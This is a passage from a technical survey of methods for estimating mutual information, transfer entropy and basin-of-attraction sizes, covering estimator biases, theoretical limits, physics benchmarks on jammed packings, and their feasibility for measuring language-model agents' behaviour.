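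*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same problem with mutual information. The Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits when data were plentiful, less than the variation between random seeds, but 3.7 bits when data were sparse, and some of the sparse-data estimates fell to about −3 bits after correction. Mutual information cannot be negative, so these estimates are clearly wrong. Other standard corrections in the same comparison, including some designed for sparse data, also failed, but without producing values that were obviously wrong.

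Longer histories make the problem worse because there are more combinations to count. If both processes have $C$ states, using $k$ past steps of one and $l$ of the other gives $C^{k+l+1}$ combinations (*Transfer entropy for finite data*, 2025). For 16 states, adding one step to both histories multiplies the number of combinations by 256. The table gives the sample size at which the bias is 0.1 bits according to the first-order formula.

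| Quantity, 16 states per variable | Combinations | Samples for a bias of 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 256 | 1,600 |
| Transfer entropy, one past step of each | 4,096 | 26,000 |
| Transfer entropy, two past steps of each | 1 million | 7 million |
| Transfer entropy, three past steps of each | 268 million | 1.8 billion |

An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would need more than two years to produce seven million steps. Using a shorter history requires less data, but if that history leaves out part of the state, the estimate can show transfer where there is none.

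Researchers can measure the bias, rather than correct it, by using data in which no transfer is possible. Walker and Newhall (2018) do this in *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* for simulated neurons recorded over many short trials. They compute the transfer entropy from one neuron to another within each trial, then from the first neuron in one trial to the second in a different trial. No information can pass between separate trials, so the second set of values is a baseline that shows what the estimator produces when there is no transfer. They count a link as real only if the within-trial values are significantly higher than the baseline. Each pair of neurons has its own baseline because neurons that fire more often have higher estimates whether or not they are connected.

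An experimenter could do the same with an agent by pairing the actions from one run with the observations from another. This shows whether actions and observations depend on each other beyond what the runs have in common, but not how many bits of information they share.

### A limit on every guaranteed estimate

A cleverer estimator might seem to be the answer. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that there is a limit to what any estimator can guarantee. Suppose a procedure turns $N$ samples into a number $B$, and whatever distribution the samples come from, $B$ is no higher than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any $N$ of at least 50, with a probability of at least 96%,

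$$B\le 2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

This limit is 18.8 nats (27 bits) with 1,000 samples and 47 bits with a million. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof turns the question into one about entropy. Two discrete variables can't share more information than either contains, so any guaranteed lower bound on their mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy of each. (McAllester and Stratos extend this to continuous variables by dividing their ranges into bins.) If nothing is known about the outcomes in advance, the only evidence about their entropy is how often they repeat.

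By the birthday calculation, 1,000 draws from 34 million equally likely outcomes (about 25 bits of entropy) have a 98.5% chance of containing no repeats. With 34 trillion outcomes (about 45 bits), repeats are even less likely. A sample without repeats is therefore consistent with an entropy of 25 bits, 45 bits or more, so a lower bound computed from such a sample can't go much above 25 bits if it has to be right in every case.

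McAllester and Stratos apply this idea to any distribution. They keep the probabilities of the $kN^2$ most likely outcomes and spread the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$ outcomes. The altered distribution has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2) = 2\ln N + \ln 2k$. The rare outcomes almost never repeat in $N$ draws from either distribution, and when they don't, each pattern of repeats has the same probability under both. The bound has to be low for the altered distribution, so it is nearly always as low for the original. Setting $k = 34$ is enough for the stated confidence, and $\ln 2k$ is then about 4.2, which is within the theorem's 5 nats.

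The theorem allows accurate estimates that come without a guarantee, and guarantees that rely on an assumption about the distribution. It also doesn't limit upper bounds. The limit is irrelevant when there is little information to measure. For example, an agent that chooses among 16 actions can put at most 4 bits into a single choice. The limit matters for long action sequences, pages of text and the activations of a large network, which could share hundreds of bits.

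### The cap on InfoNCE

Variational estimators avoid counting by relying on a trained critic's scores for true and shuffled pairs. One of the most widely used is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It works like a multiple-choice test. The experimenter takes $K$ true pairs, and for each $x_i$ the critic scores all $K$ values of $y$, only one of which belongs with it:

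$$I_{\text{NCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the critic's score. The numerator is the exponentiated score of the correct candidate, and the denominator is the average exponentiated score over all candidates.

The original derivation used an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first exact proof that this quantity is never higher than the true mutual information. They start from another bound, known as NWJ, which holds for any critic $T$:

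$$I(X;Y)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{T-1}]$$

They then let $T$ be 1 plus the logarithm of the fraction in InfoNCE. The exponential in the second term becomes the fraction, which averages exactly 1 over the $K$ candidates. The two 1s cancel, leaving InfoNCE.

The cap follows from the same fraction. The numerator is one of the $K$ positive terms averaged in the denominator, so the denominator is at least $1/K$ of the numerator, and the fraction can't exceed $K$. The estimate therefore can't exceed $\ln K$, which for $K=512$ is 6.24 nats, or exactly 9 bits. With a perfect critic, the estimate would be close to 9 bits whether the true value was 20 bits or 1,000. A result near the cap shows only that the true value is probably at least that large.

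Raising the cap takes a lot of computation, because the critic has to score $K^2$ pairs. To measure 20 bits, $K$ would have to be at least a million, which means a trillion scores per batch. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes how the cap affects networks trained to maximize such bounds. In a video with many objects, a few of them are enough to distinguish the correct next frame from randomly sampled ones, so the network often doesn't encode the others.

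### Why MINE is unstable

MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, uses a different bound, due to Donsker and Varadhan:

$$I(X;Y)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{T}]$$

This bound has no cap like InfoNCE's, but its second term, an average of exponentials over shuffled pairs, is hard to estimate. For the best possible critic, $e^T$ equals the ratio $p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))$ up to a constant factor. The ratio averages 1 over all shuffled pairs, but very rare pairs with enormous values may account for nearly all of that average.

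Suppose $x$ and $y$ are copies of the same random 20-bit string. About one shuffled pair in a million matches. The ratio $p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))$ is $2^{20}$ for a match and 0 otherwise, so its true average over shuffled pairs is 1. A batch of 512 shuffled pairs almost certainly contains no match, which makes the batch average 0. About one batch in 2,000 contains a match, and its average is then 2,048.

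Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that something like this happens in general. With $n$ shuffled pairs, the variance of the average is at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats. Keeping the variance steady as the information grows therefore takes exponentially larger batches. NWJ has the same problem. A critic with less extreme scores would give a steadier result, but the bound would be looser.

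MINE's estimates are also not lower bounds on mutual information. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true average, and this pushes the estimate up. Poole and colleagues conclude that the estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. The paper that introduced MINE claimed to prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplied an inequality and that the number grows exponentially.

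Several researchers have tried to compromise between the two methods. Song and Ermon limit how large or small the ratio can be when averaging over shuffled pairs, which reduces the variance but adds bias. Poole and colleagues blend InfoNCE with NWJ using a weight $\alpha$, which raises the cap from $\ln K$ to $\ln(K/\alpha)$. With $K=512$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the cap is 15.6 bits instead of 9, but the variance is higher. A third approach puts a chain of intermediate distributions between the true pairs and the shuffled ones, so that each critic only has to distinguish two similar distributions. This takes more computation and requires constructing a suitable chain.

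### Ways round, and what they assume

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies, $H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$. Each entropy is estimated by the average log loss of a trained model on fresh data, with one model predicting $X$ without $Y$ and the other predicting $X$ from $Y$. This loss can't be lower than the true entropy, apart from sampling noise that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ even when the entropy is large. The method relies on both losses being too high by about the same amount. If the first is 30 bits too high and the second is 10 bits too high, the mutual information estimate is 20 bits too high.

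McAllester and Stratos applied this to pairs of related news articles and estimated 120 bits of mutual information. With their roughly 68,000 training pairs, no assumption-free method could guarantee more than 39 bits. The larger figure may well be closer to the truth, but it depends entirely on the two models. When they shuffled the articles, the estimate was −2.4 bits rather than zero, so the models' errors did not cancel completely.

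When the entropy of $X$ is known, any model that predicts $X$ from $Y$ gives a lower bound on their mutual information, as Poole and colleagues explain. This could help estimate effective empowerment, where $X$ is the agent's action and $Y$ a later state. If a language model picks from a short list of actions, the experimenter can often read off the probability of each one and calculate the entropy of the choice. A second model then predicts the action from the later state, and better predictions give a higher bound. Calculating the entropy is harder if the agent writes out its reasoning first, because the experimenter must then average the action probabilities over many possible pieces of reasoning.

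Another approach is to assume that high-dimensional data have a simple underlying structure. A camera image of the corridor agent from the first section might have a million pixels, but only the agent's position and the food's location vary. Reversible transformations of each variable don't change mutual information, so the experimenter can compress $X$ and $Y$ to a few numbers each and estimate the information there. This assumes that the compression keeps everything the two variables share. If it loses some of that, the true value after compression is too low, because compression can never add information. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) use the fact that reversible transformations preserve mutual information to build complicated test data with a known answer.

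Generative methods learn the distributions themselves and then calculate the information from them. Normalizing flows, for example, are networks that transform data into a simpler form through reversible steps. If the transformed variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, a short formula gives their mutual information. This assumes that the real dependence fits the chosen family of distributions. Foresti and colleagues cite a result that limits the error if the fitted model is internally consistent. The error is then no larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, but that divergence is usually unknown too.

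Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data step by step, don't require a choice of family and have no built-in cap. But they need enough data to learn everything about $X$ and $Y$, including the parts of each that are unrelated to the other. Foresti and colleagues found that generative estimators tend to overestimate when samples are few.

### When exact transfer entropy misstates influence

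The problems so far come from not knowing the true probabilities, but transfer entropy has another that would remain even if we knew them. James, Barnett and Crutchfield argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy can overstate flow and understate influence. The coin-matching agent from the first section is an example of overstated flow.

In their second example, $X$ and $Y$ are independent sequences of coin flips, and $Z$ is the exclusive-or of the previous values of $X$ and $Y$, which is 1 if they differed and 0 if they were the same. The transfer entropies from $X$ to $Z$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ are both 0, yet changing either flip alone always changes $Z$. Encryption with a random key as long as the message works the same way. If an agent decrypts incoming messages and acts on them, someone who records only the encrypted text and the actions will find no transfer entropy between them,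 even though the messages determine what the agent does.

Conditioning on the third process reveals the influence but counts it twice. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Z$ given $Y$ is 1 bit, and the transfer entropy from $Y$ to $Z$ given $X$ is also 1 bit. These sum to 2 bits, although $Z$ contains only 1.

Both errors arise because conditioning on a variable removes the information that two sources both provide but adds the information that they provide only in combination. James, Barnett and Crutchfield would count only what a source provides by itself as flow, but no way of measuring this was generally accepted when they wrote. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses a later variant called intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out the combined part. If it equals ordinary transfer entropy, the overstatement doesn't arise. *Hidden Structures of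 Information Transport Underlying Spiral Wave Dynamics* (2016) defends using the ordinary measure on the grounds that its model's equations avoid such cases, but nobody has comparable equations for a language-model agent.

Another reply is that transfer entropy is meant to measure prediction, not causation. Walker and Newhall define it as an improvement in predicting one process from the past of another, and Barnett and Bossomaier show that it is a comparison between two predictive models. On this view, 0 bits is correct in the exclusive-or case, because $X$ alone doesn't help predict $Z$. James, Barnett and Crutchfield accept the measure as a reduction in uncertainty but object to calling it flow or transfer.

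This reply seems right, but it limits what transfer entropy can contribute to a measure of goal-directedness. Whether an agent would have acted differently with different information is a causal question, and answering it generally takes counterfactual rollouts. In the exclusive-or case, flipping either $X$ or $Y$ would reveal that variable's influence, so the experiment would show that both matter but not how to divide the one bit between them.

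## Basin estimators tested on systems with known behaviour

Some systems have so many attractors that random starts would hardly ever reach the same one twice. Physicists who study packed spheres measure basins in such systems with a method that starts at a known attractor and works outwards. In small packings, they can check the method by also counting how often random starts reach each attractor.

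The particles are soft disks or spheres in a box, and they push each other apart when they overlap. A state is the list of all their positions. From any starting state, the particles move downhill in energy until they jam in an arrangement where no small movement lowers the energy. Each jammed arrangement is an attractor. Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, found that the number of jammed arrangements grows exponentially with the number of disks. Their fit gives about 60 arrangements for 8 disks and 49,000 for 16. If the trend continued, 100 disks would have about $10^{35}$.

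### Loosening a spring

Imagine a walker that moves at random through state space, tied to the attractor by a spring of stiffness $k$. The spring makes a state at distance $u$ from the attractor less likely by a factor of $e^{-ku^2/2}$, and the walker may not leave the basin $B$. The walker's effective volume is

$$Q(k)=\int_B e^{-ku^2/2}\,dx$$

Without a spring, $k$ is 0 and $Q(0)$ is the volume of the basin, which is the quantity of interest.

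The calculation begins with a spring whose stiffness, $k_{\max}$, is high enough that the walker hardly moves. If only the spring confined the walker, its positions would form a Gaussian cloud with a volume of $(2\pi/k_{\max})^{n/2}$ in $n$ dimensions. Xu and colleagues choose $k_{\max}$ so that more than 90% of this cloud lies inside the basin, then multiply the cloud's volume by the exact fraction inside to get $Q(k_{\max})$.

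They then loosen the spring in stages. At each stage the walker proposes small random steps. After every proposal, the program runs the system downhill from the new state and rejects the step if the run ends at a different attractor. It also records the average squared distance from the attractor, because this determines how fast the effective volume grows as the spring loosens. Adding up the logarithms of the volume ratios from stage to stage gives the volume $V$ of the whole basin:

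$$\ln V=\ln Q(k_{\max})+\int_0^{k_{\max}}\tfrac12\langle u^2\rangle_k\,dk$$

Suppose the basin is $10^{30}$ times as large as the starting cloud. No direct comparison could measure that ratio, but 30 ordinary measurements can, if each covers a tenfold increase in volume. If each measurement has an independent error of 5%, the error in the final volume is about 27%, which is small for a ratio this large.

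### Checks against counting and against a second calculation

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 8 to 16 disks in two dimensions, so each system had at most 32 coordinates. They ran up to 100 million random starts, enough to find practically every jammed arrangement, and counted how often each occurred. They compared these frequencies with the spring volumes for every arrangement of 8, 10 and 12 disks, and for 1,000 arrangements each of 14 and 16. The frequencies and volumes agreed closely across the plotted range, although the paper gives no average error.

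The comparison tests the sampling better than the labels. Xu and colleagues used a fast optimizer called L-BFGS to decide where each run ended in both the counting and the spring method, so a wrong label could have affected both in the same way. For 8 disks, they also measured the volumes with true downhill paths and found very similar values. That is reassuring, but a basin's volume can be correct even if many points are mislabelled, as long as the basin gains about as many points as it loses.

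In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) studied systems of up to 32 spheres in three dimensions, which gives 93 dimensions once the overall position is fixed. They combined the stages with the multi-state Bennett acceptance ratio, a method that uses the whole distribution of distances at each stage instead of just the average, and also estimates its own statistical error. They used 31 walkers and one set of directly drawn points, and half of the springs pushed outwards to make the walkers explore the far parts of the basin. The procedure took 10 billion steps, each followed by an energy minimization.

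The volumes agreed very well with thermodynamic integration, the usual name for the integral above, though the evidence is again a plot with no numerical error given. Halving or doubling the radius of the reference sphere changed the result by less than the statistical uncertainty. However, the integration used data from a subset of the same walkers, so the agreement shows only that the two calculations are consistent. Both would miss any part of the basin that no walker reached.

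Martiniani and colleagues also show why a simpler method fails for disordered packings. This method involves drawing random points at each distance from the attractor and counting how many belong to the basin. At the distances where most of the basin's volume lies, only about one point in $10^{30}$ belongs to it.

### What the method would need from an agent

The spring method needs a fast test of whether a state belongs to the basin, because the walker repeats the test at every step. A typical measurement takes about a million steps, so it would take about 19 years if each test were a ten-minute rollout of a language-model agent. The test should also give the same answer every time for the same state, which an agent that samples its tokens does not guarantee.

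The spring also has to be attached to a point. A jammed packing is a single point in a continuous space, apart from a few loose particles that physicists remove before comparing two packings. An agent's target, however, is usually a large set of states, such as every version of a program that passes its tests. There is also no obvious distance between two contexts for a spring to act on. A small recurrent network that runs without noise and settles at a fixed point comes much closer to meeting these requirements.

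### Runs assigned to the wrong basin

In a packing, an attractor's basin is the set of states from which the steepest downhill path leads to that attractor. Following this path accurately is slow, so physicists have usually used faster optimizers that depart from it. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the energy landscape and takes longer steps. FIRE gives the system momentum, like a ball rolling downhill. Both reliably reach an energy minimum, but it may not be the one at the end of the steepest path.

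*Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms* (Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues, 2013) tested optimizers on a system of three particles with four attractors. For 170,607 starting states, it compared the attractor each optimizer found with the one found by steepest descent in small steps. FIRE's answer differed for 3.7% of the starting states with small steps and 11.2% with larger ones. L-BFGS differed for 6% to 17%, depending on its settings, and the worst optimizer differed for 23.5%. Some of the resulting basin maps had intricate boundaries that still showed structure under magnification.

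These errors are small compared with those in larger systems. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) used CVODE, a program that follows the path of a differential equation to a chosen accuracy. They tightened the accuracy until the basin labels stopped changing, and treated those labels as correct. With 10,000 random starts for 8 disks (14 dimensions), the optimizer FIRE gave the correct label about 70% of the time and the optimizer L-BFGS about 40%. From 64 disks (126 dimensions) upwards, both were almost never right. On a two-dimensional slice through the state space of 128 disks, both mislabelled all 640,000 starting points.

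The errors also made smooth basins look fractal. Suryadevara and colleagues measured the box-counting dimension of basin boundaries on such slices, which is 1 for a smooth curve and higher for a fractal one. The table shows the average dimension for the ten largest basins at two densities, the lower of which is closer to the point where the disks only just jam.

| Packing fraction | CVODE | FIRE | L-BFGS |
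|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.40 |

The uncertainties are between 0.05 and 0.09, so at the higher density FIRE's value is not clearly different from CVODE's. But the optimizers' values rise as the system approaches jamming and CVODE's do not, which suggests that the apparent fractal structure comes from the optimizers.

Wrong labels also bias volumes. Suryadevara and colleagues applied the spring method to five basins at each of several sizes, from 16 to 128 disks. Both optimizers gave larger volumes than CVODE, and the gap grew with the number of disks. FIRE was accurate near the attractor, but further out it included many points from other basins. In high dimensions a slightly wider shell has far more volume, so these points added a lot to the estimates. Smaller basins must have lost what the larger ones gained, since the total volume is fixed.

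Schultz and colleagues found that rounding errors at ordinary fractal boundaries barely changed basin shares, presumably because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. The optimizers' errors do not cancel because they are biased towards large basins.

Accurate labels take longer to compute. CVODE's running time grows roughly as the number of disks to the power 5/2, compared with 3/2 for the optimizers, and a full volume measurement for 128 disks takes weeks on one computing node. The optimizers remain adequate for starting points very close to an attractor. Adjusting their settings does not eliminate their errors. For 8 disks, L-BFGS was right about 62% of the time with the largest step limit and only about 1% with the smallest, although small steps are often thought to be safer.

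Whether a basin label is wrong depends on the system being studied. Someone who trains a neural network with momentum wants to know where training with momentum ends up, so even an exact path of steepest descent would give the wrong answer. Similarly, an experimenter who replaces an agent with a smaller model to save compute measures the smaller model's basins.

The usual standard error reflects only the sampling of starting states, and more runs do not correct bad labels. Suppose an agent recovers from 1% of disturbances, and an automatic judge mislabels 2% of both successes and failures. The estimated basin share will be about 3%, because the judge's false successes outnumber the real ones. A million runs would make the error bar very small but leave the estimate at about 3%. Experimenters could use Suryadevara and colleagues' check, repeating some runs with a later cutoff and a stricter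 judge to see whether the labels change.

### Finding attractors by recurrence

Everything so far assumes that the attractors are known, or at least easy to recognize when a run reaches one. But an attractor may be a cycle or a chaotic set, in which case the run never stops moving. In *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction*, Datseris and Wagemakers (2021) use the fact that a run on an attractor keeps returning to the same places.

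The program divides state space into cells and marks each cell that a run visits. When the run has landed in already marked cells 100 times in a row, the program records an attractor and labels the cells the run visits next as part of it. Later runs are quicker because the program can stop a run after a few consecutive steps in the cells of a known attractor, or after ten consecutive steps in those of a known basin.

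Datseris and Wagemakers tested the method on nine cases with two to six dimensions. They report that it found the expected basins in every case, but give no error rates. In a three-dimensional weather model, they used a grid of a million cells and found three attractors with basin shares of about 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25. Two of these attractors lie so close together that a coarser grid would have merged them. In a four-dimensional system with about 26 attractors, nobody knows whether the method found them all.

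The method can't be used in large systems because of its grid. A grid with 21 cells along each of 10 dimensions has 17 trillion cells, more than a desktop computer can store. Datseris and Wagemakers recommend random sampling for such systems. Waiting for recurrences could still help to decide when a conversation has settled, but somebody would first have to define what counts as returning to the same state.

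### Reusing runs when a setting changes

Researchers often want to know how a basin share changes as they vary a setting, such as the strength of the coupling between oscillators. Sampling afresh at each value is wasteful if the basins have hardly changed. Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Basin Tracking*, carry the old counts forward at a discount and add a few new runs:

$$\alpha_i'=\gamma\,\alpha_i+c_i$$

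Here $\alpha_i$ is the accumulated count for attractor $i$, $c_i$ is the number of new runs that reach it, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The estimated share is $\alpha_i'$ divided by the total for all attractors. With $\gamma=0.7$ and 20 new runs at each setting, that total eventually levels off at about 67. Before combining the counts, the program checks whether the accumulated history predicts the new results better than a prior that uses no history. If it doesn't, the program discards the history and takes a large new sample.

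The largest test used a 300-dimensional network of 100 chaotic oscillators. Haerter and colleagues estimated the share of initial conditions that lead to synchronization at 50 coupling strengths. They used 20 runs at each, and 200 whenever the program reset, which happened at about 8% of the coupling strengths. The estimates differed from those of ordinary random sampling by 0.043 (root mean square). Using 200 runs at every coupling strength would have taken 5.75 times as many runs.

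If a basin with a 2% share appears between one setting and the next, 20 runs have a 67% chance of missing it. Labels may have been wrong here too. Haerter and colleagues found higher synchronization shares than an earlier study of the same kind of network. They had seen signs of instability with some standard solvers, and the earlier study did not fully describe how it solved the equations, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the numerical method.

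### Learning the boundary

In *Generative Learning of Separatrices*, Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues (2026) try to map the boundary between basins instead of measuring their volumes. They train a neural network to predict which attractor each starting state leads to, then run it repeatedly on each state with random parts switched off. The states whose predictions disagree most are probably near a boundary. They then train a generative model on the most uncertain 10% of states to produce more states like them.

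Crabtree and colleagues tested this method on two systems with two dimensions, using 40,000 labelled starting points for each, and on the three-dimensional Lorenz system, a simple model of convection. In two dimensions, the reported errors compare the generated points with points where the classifier was uncertain, so they don't show whether either set lies on the true boundary. For the Lorenz system, they computed the boundary independently, using the system's equations. The average distance between generated and true boundary points was 1.58, compared with 3.05 for the classifier alone, and the generated points covered 99% of the boundary. But the largest error was 20.6, slightly more than the distance between the two attractors.

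Crabtree and colleagues expect the method to suit systems with many dimensions, but point out several sources of bias. The classifier can be uncertain because a state is near a boundary or because its training data has few examples from that region. It also smooths out fine detail and tends to enlarge basins that are overrepresented in the training data. The ring of oscillators would be a hard test, because nearly every random state of the ring is close to a boundary.

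### Small kicks and large ones

A basin share includes both the part of the basin near the attractor and the part further away. Perturbing the system from the attractor at two scales can separate them. Small, gradually increasing perturbations show how large a disturbance the system can undergo and still return to the attractor. Very large perturbations or random starting states show whether much of the basin's volume lies far away.

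Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues used this test on their moving oscillators, known as swarmalators. The million random starts that never reached the patterns put each basin share below about three in a million with 95% confidence. The small kicks shifted every position and phase by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Patterns with $q$ twists survived up to about

$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{0.46}{\sqrt{q^2+1}}$$

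whatever the number of oscillators. In these patterns an oscillator's phase is $q$ times its position plus a constant, so an error in position matters $q$ times as much. That accounts for the shape of the formula, while the 0.46 comes from the simulations. With 60 swarmalators there are 120 dimensions, and the kick of about 0.2 radians that a pattern with $q=2$ survives has a total length of about 2.2.

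A kick test also depends on correct labels. Suryadevara and colleagues ran one on a system of 1,024 disks, in 2,046 dimensions. They used 13 random states for CVODE and 43 for the optimizers, tried 1,000 kicks at each of 30 distances from each state, and recorded how often the system still reached the same attractor. With CVODE, the basin extended well beyond each state and had a clear length scale. With L-BFGS, even tiny kicks led to a different attractor, which would wrongly suggest that the basins had almost no solid core.

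The kick test seems the easiest of these methods to adapt to a language-model agent, because it needs only a starting point, a range of disturbances and a reliable label. At ten minutes per run, 100 runs at each of ten disturbance sizes would take about a week, and the standard error at each size would be at most 0.05. The experimenter would have to choose a measure of disturbance size, such as the number of false search results in the context.

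## Information estimators tested against known values

Physicists could check the spring method on small packings by counting how often random starts reached each attractor. Researchers can rarely check estimates of mutual information independently, so they test the estimators on artificial data for which they know the true value.

### How a benchmark knows the answer

The simplest test data are two normally distributed variables with correlation $\rho$, which share

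$$I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)\ \text{nats}$$

Two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 0.83 nats of mutual information. Mutual information adds across independent pairs, so ten such pairs form two ten-dimensional variables that share 8.3 nats.

Normal data are too easy a test, because the mutual information can be calculated from the correlations. Applying a reversible map to a variable makes the test harder without changing the mutual information. For example, cubing every value of $x$ loses no information, since $x$ can be recovered from its cube, but the correlation no longer gives the right answer. Foresti and colleagues trained normalizing flows to transform normal data into interleaved half-circles, concentric circles and an S-shaped sheet.

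If the map is not quite reversible, the supposed true value is only an upper limit. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, passed ten-dimensional normal data through random neural networks with ten outputs. Every estimator they tried gave values below the expected amount, even with unlimited data, probably because the networks flattened some of the differences between inputs. When the networks had 500 outputs, a difference flattened in one output was still present in others, and the best estimators recovered the expected amount.

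Benchmarks can also use real images. The experimenter picks a digit from 0 to 9 at random and then two different handwritten examples of it. If the digit is legible in both images and the images have nothing else in common, their mutual information is exactly the entropy of the digit, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats (3.3 bits). Foresti and colleagues also made a continuous version, in which the two images have correlated brightness.

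These assumptions can fail. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The pairs should give 6.6 bits if the classes are perfectly distinct, but the estimates levelled off at about 4 bits. They attribute the gap to classes that look alike. Nobody knows the true value in a case like this, so the test can't show how accurate the estimator is.

### How the estimators work

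KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, needs no training. For each sample, it finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour in the combined space of $X$ and $Y$. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in $X$ alone, $n_x$, and in $Y$ alone, $n_y$. The estimate is

$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle$$

where the brackets mean an average over samples. The function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so each sample contributes roughly $\ln\big(kN/(n_xn_y)\big)$.

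Suppose there are 10,000 samples, $k$ is 4, and 200 samples are close enough in $X$ and 200 in $Y$. If the variables were independent, 2% of the 200, or 4 samples, would be close in both. That equals $k$, so the contribution is 0. If only 20 samples were close in each variable, the contribution would be $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The counts can't fall much below $k$, so the estimate can't go much above $\ln(N/k)$, here about 7.8 nats. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, so KSG averages over regions so wide that the dependence disappears. A related method, WKL, uses nearest-neighbour distances to estimate entropies.

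The variational estimators MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE only have to learn to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, whereas a generative estimator has to model the data distribution.

MINDE is a generative estimator of mutual information built on diffusion models. One version, MINDE-C, adds noise to $X$ and trains a network to remove it, sometimes with $Y$ as an extra input and sometimes without. If $Y$ is informative about $X$, including it changes the network's output. The squared differences between the two outputs, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, give the mutual information. Another version, MINDE-J, adds noise to $X$ and $Y$ together.

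InfoBridge also compares two random processes, but it learns the average drift of each process. Its formula is exact if the networks learn the drifts perfectly. Foresti and colleagues describe InfoBridge and estimators based on normalizing flows, but MINDE is the only generative estimator they ran.

### No estimator won everywhere

The table gives estimates for correlated normal data, averaged over ten repetitions, with 100,000 training samples. Foresti and colleagues made the higher-dimensional data by combining independent pairs, each with 2 nats of mutual information.

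| Dimensions of each variable | True value (nats) | KSG | WKL | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 8.23 | 6.66 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 24.98 | 9.81 | 6.24 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 60.73 | 9.51 | 6.24 | 99.58 |

InfoNCE stops at 6.24 nats, its cap for batches of 512, and MINE's estimates never exceed 10 nats. KSG's estimate peaks at about 9 nats, at eight dimensions, and then falls while the true value keeps rising. WKL's standard deviation across repetitions is about 30 nats at 16 dimensions, larger than its estimate, so its apparent advantage over these methods is unreliable. Only MINDE comes close to the true value at 16 dimensions, and at 64 it underestimates it by more than a fifth.

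MINDE's estimates also depend on the form of the data. Foresti and colleagues repeated the test after converting each coordinate to a uniform distribution, a reversible change that leaves the true value at 128 nats. MINDE-C's estimate fell from 100 to 50. On another distribution with the same true value, MINDE-J estimated 288.

With few samples, the ranking reverses and MINE is more accurate than MINDE-C. For four-dimensional normal data that share 8 nats of mutual information, MINDE-C gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. MINE's estimates were too low, but stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 nats from 100 samples to 100,000.

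Foresti and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour methods, which also need the least computation, for low-dimensional data, especially when the mutual information is high. Their detailed results are more mixed. In tests with one to three dimensions, 10,000 samples and a true value of 5 nats, the nearest-neighbour estimator WKL had an average error of 0.08 nats on one skewed distribution, compared with 0.37 for InfoNCE. But on normal data, WKL's error was 0.64, compared with 0.30 for both InfoNCE and MINE.

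WKL also failed when one of the variables was discrete. Its error almost always equaled the true value, as if it had returned zero. KSG worked well, with an error of 0.15 at 5 nats. This matters for agents because their actions are often discrete choices from a short list.

Bending the data made every method less accurate. InfoNCE's average error at 5 nats rose from 0.30 on normally distributed data to 3.19 on the S-shaped sheet. MINDE-J had the lowest error on the sheet, at 1.51.

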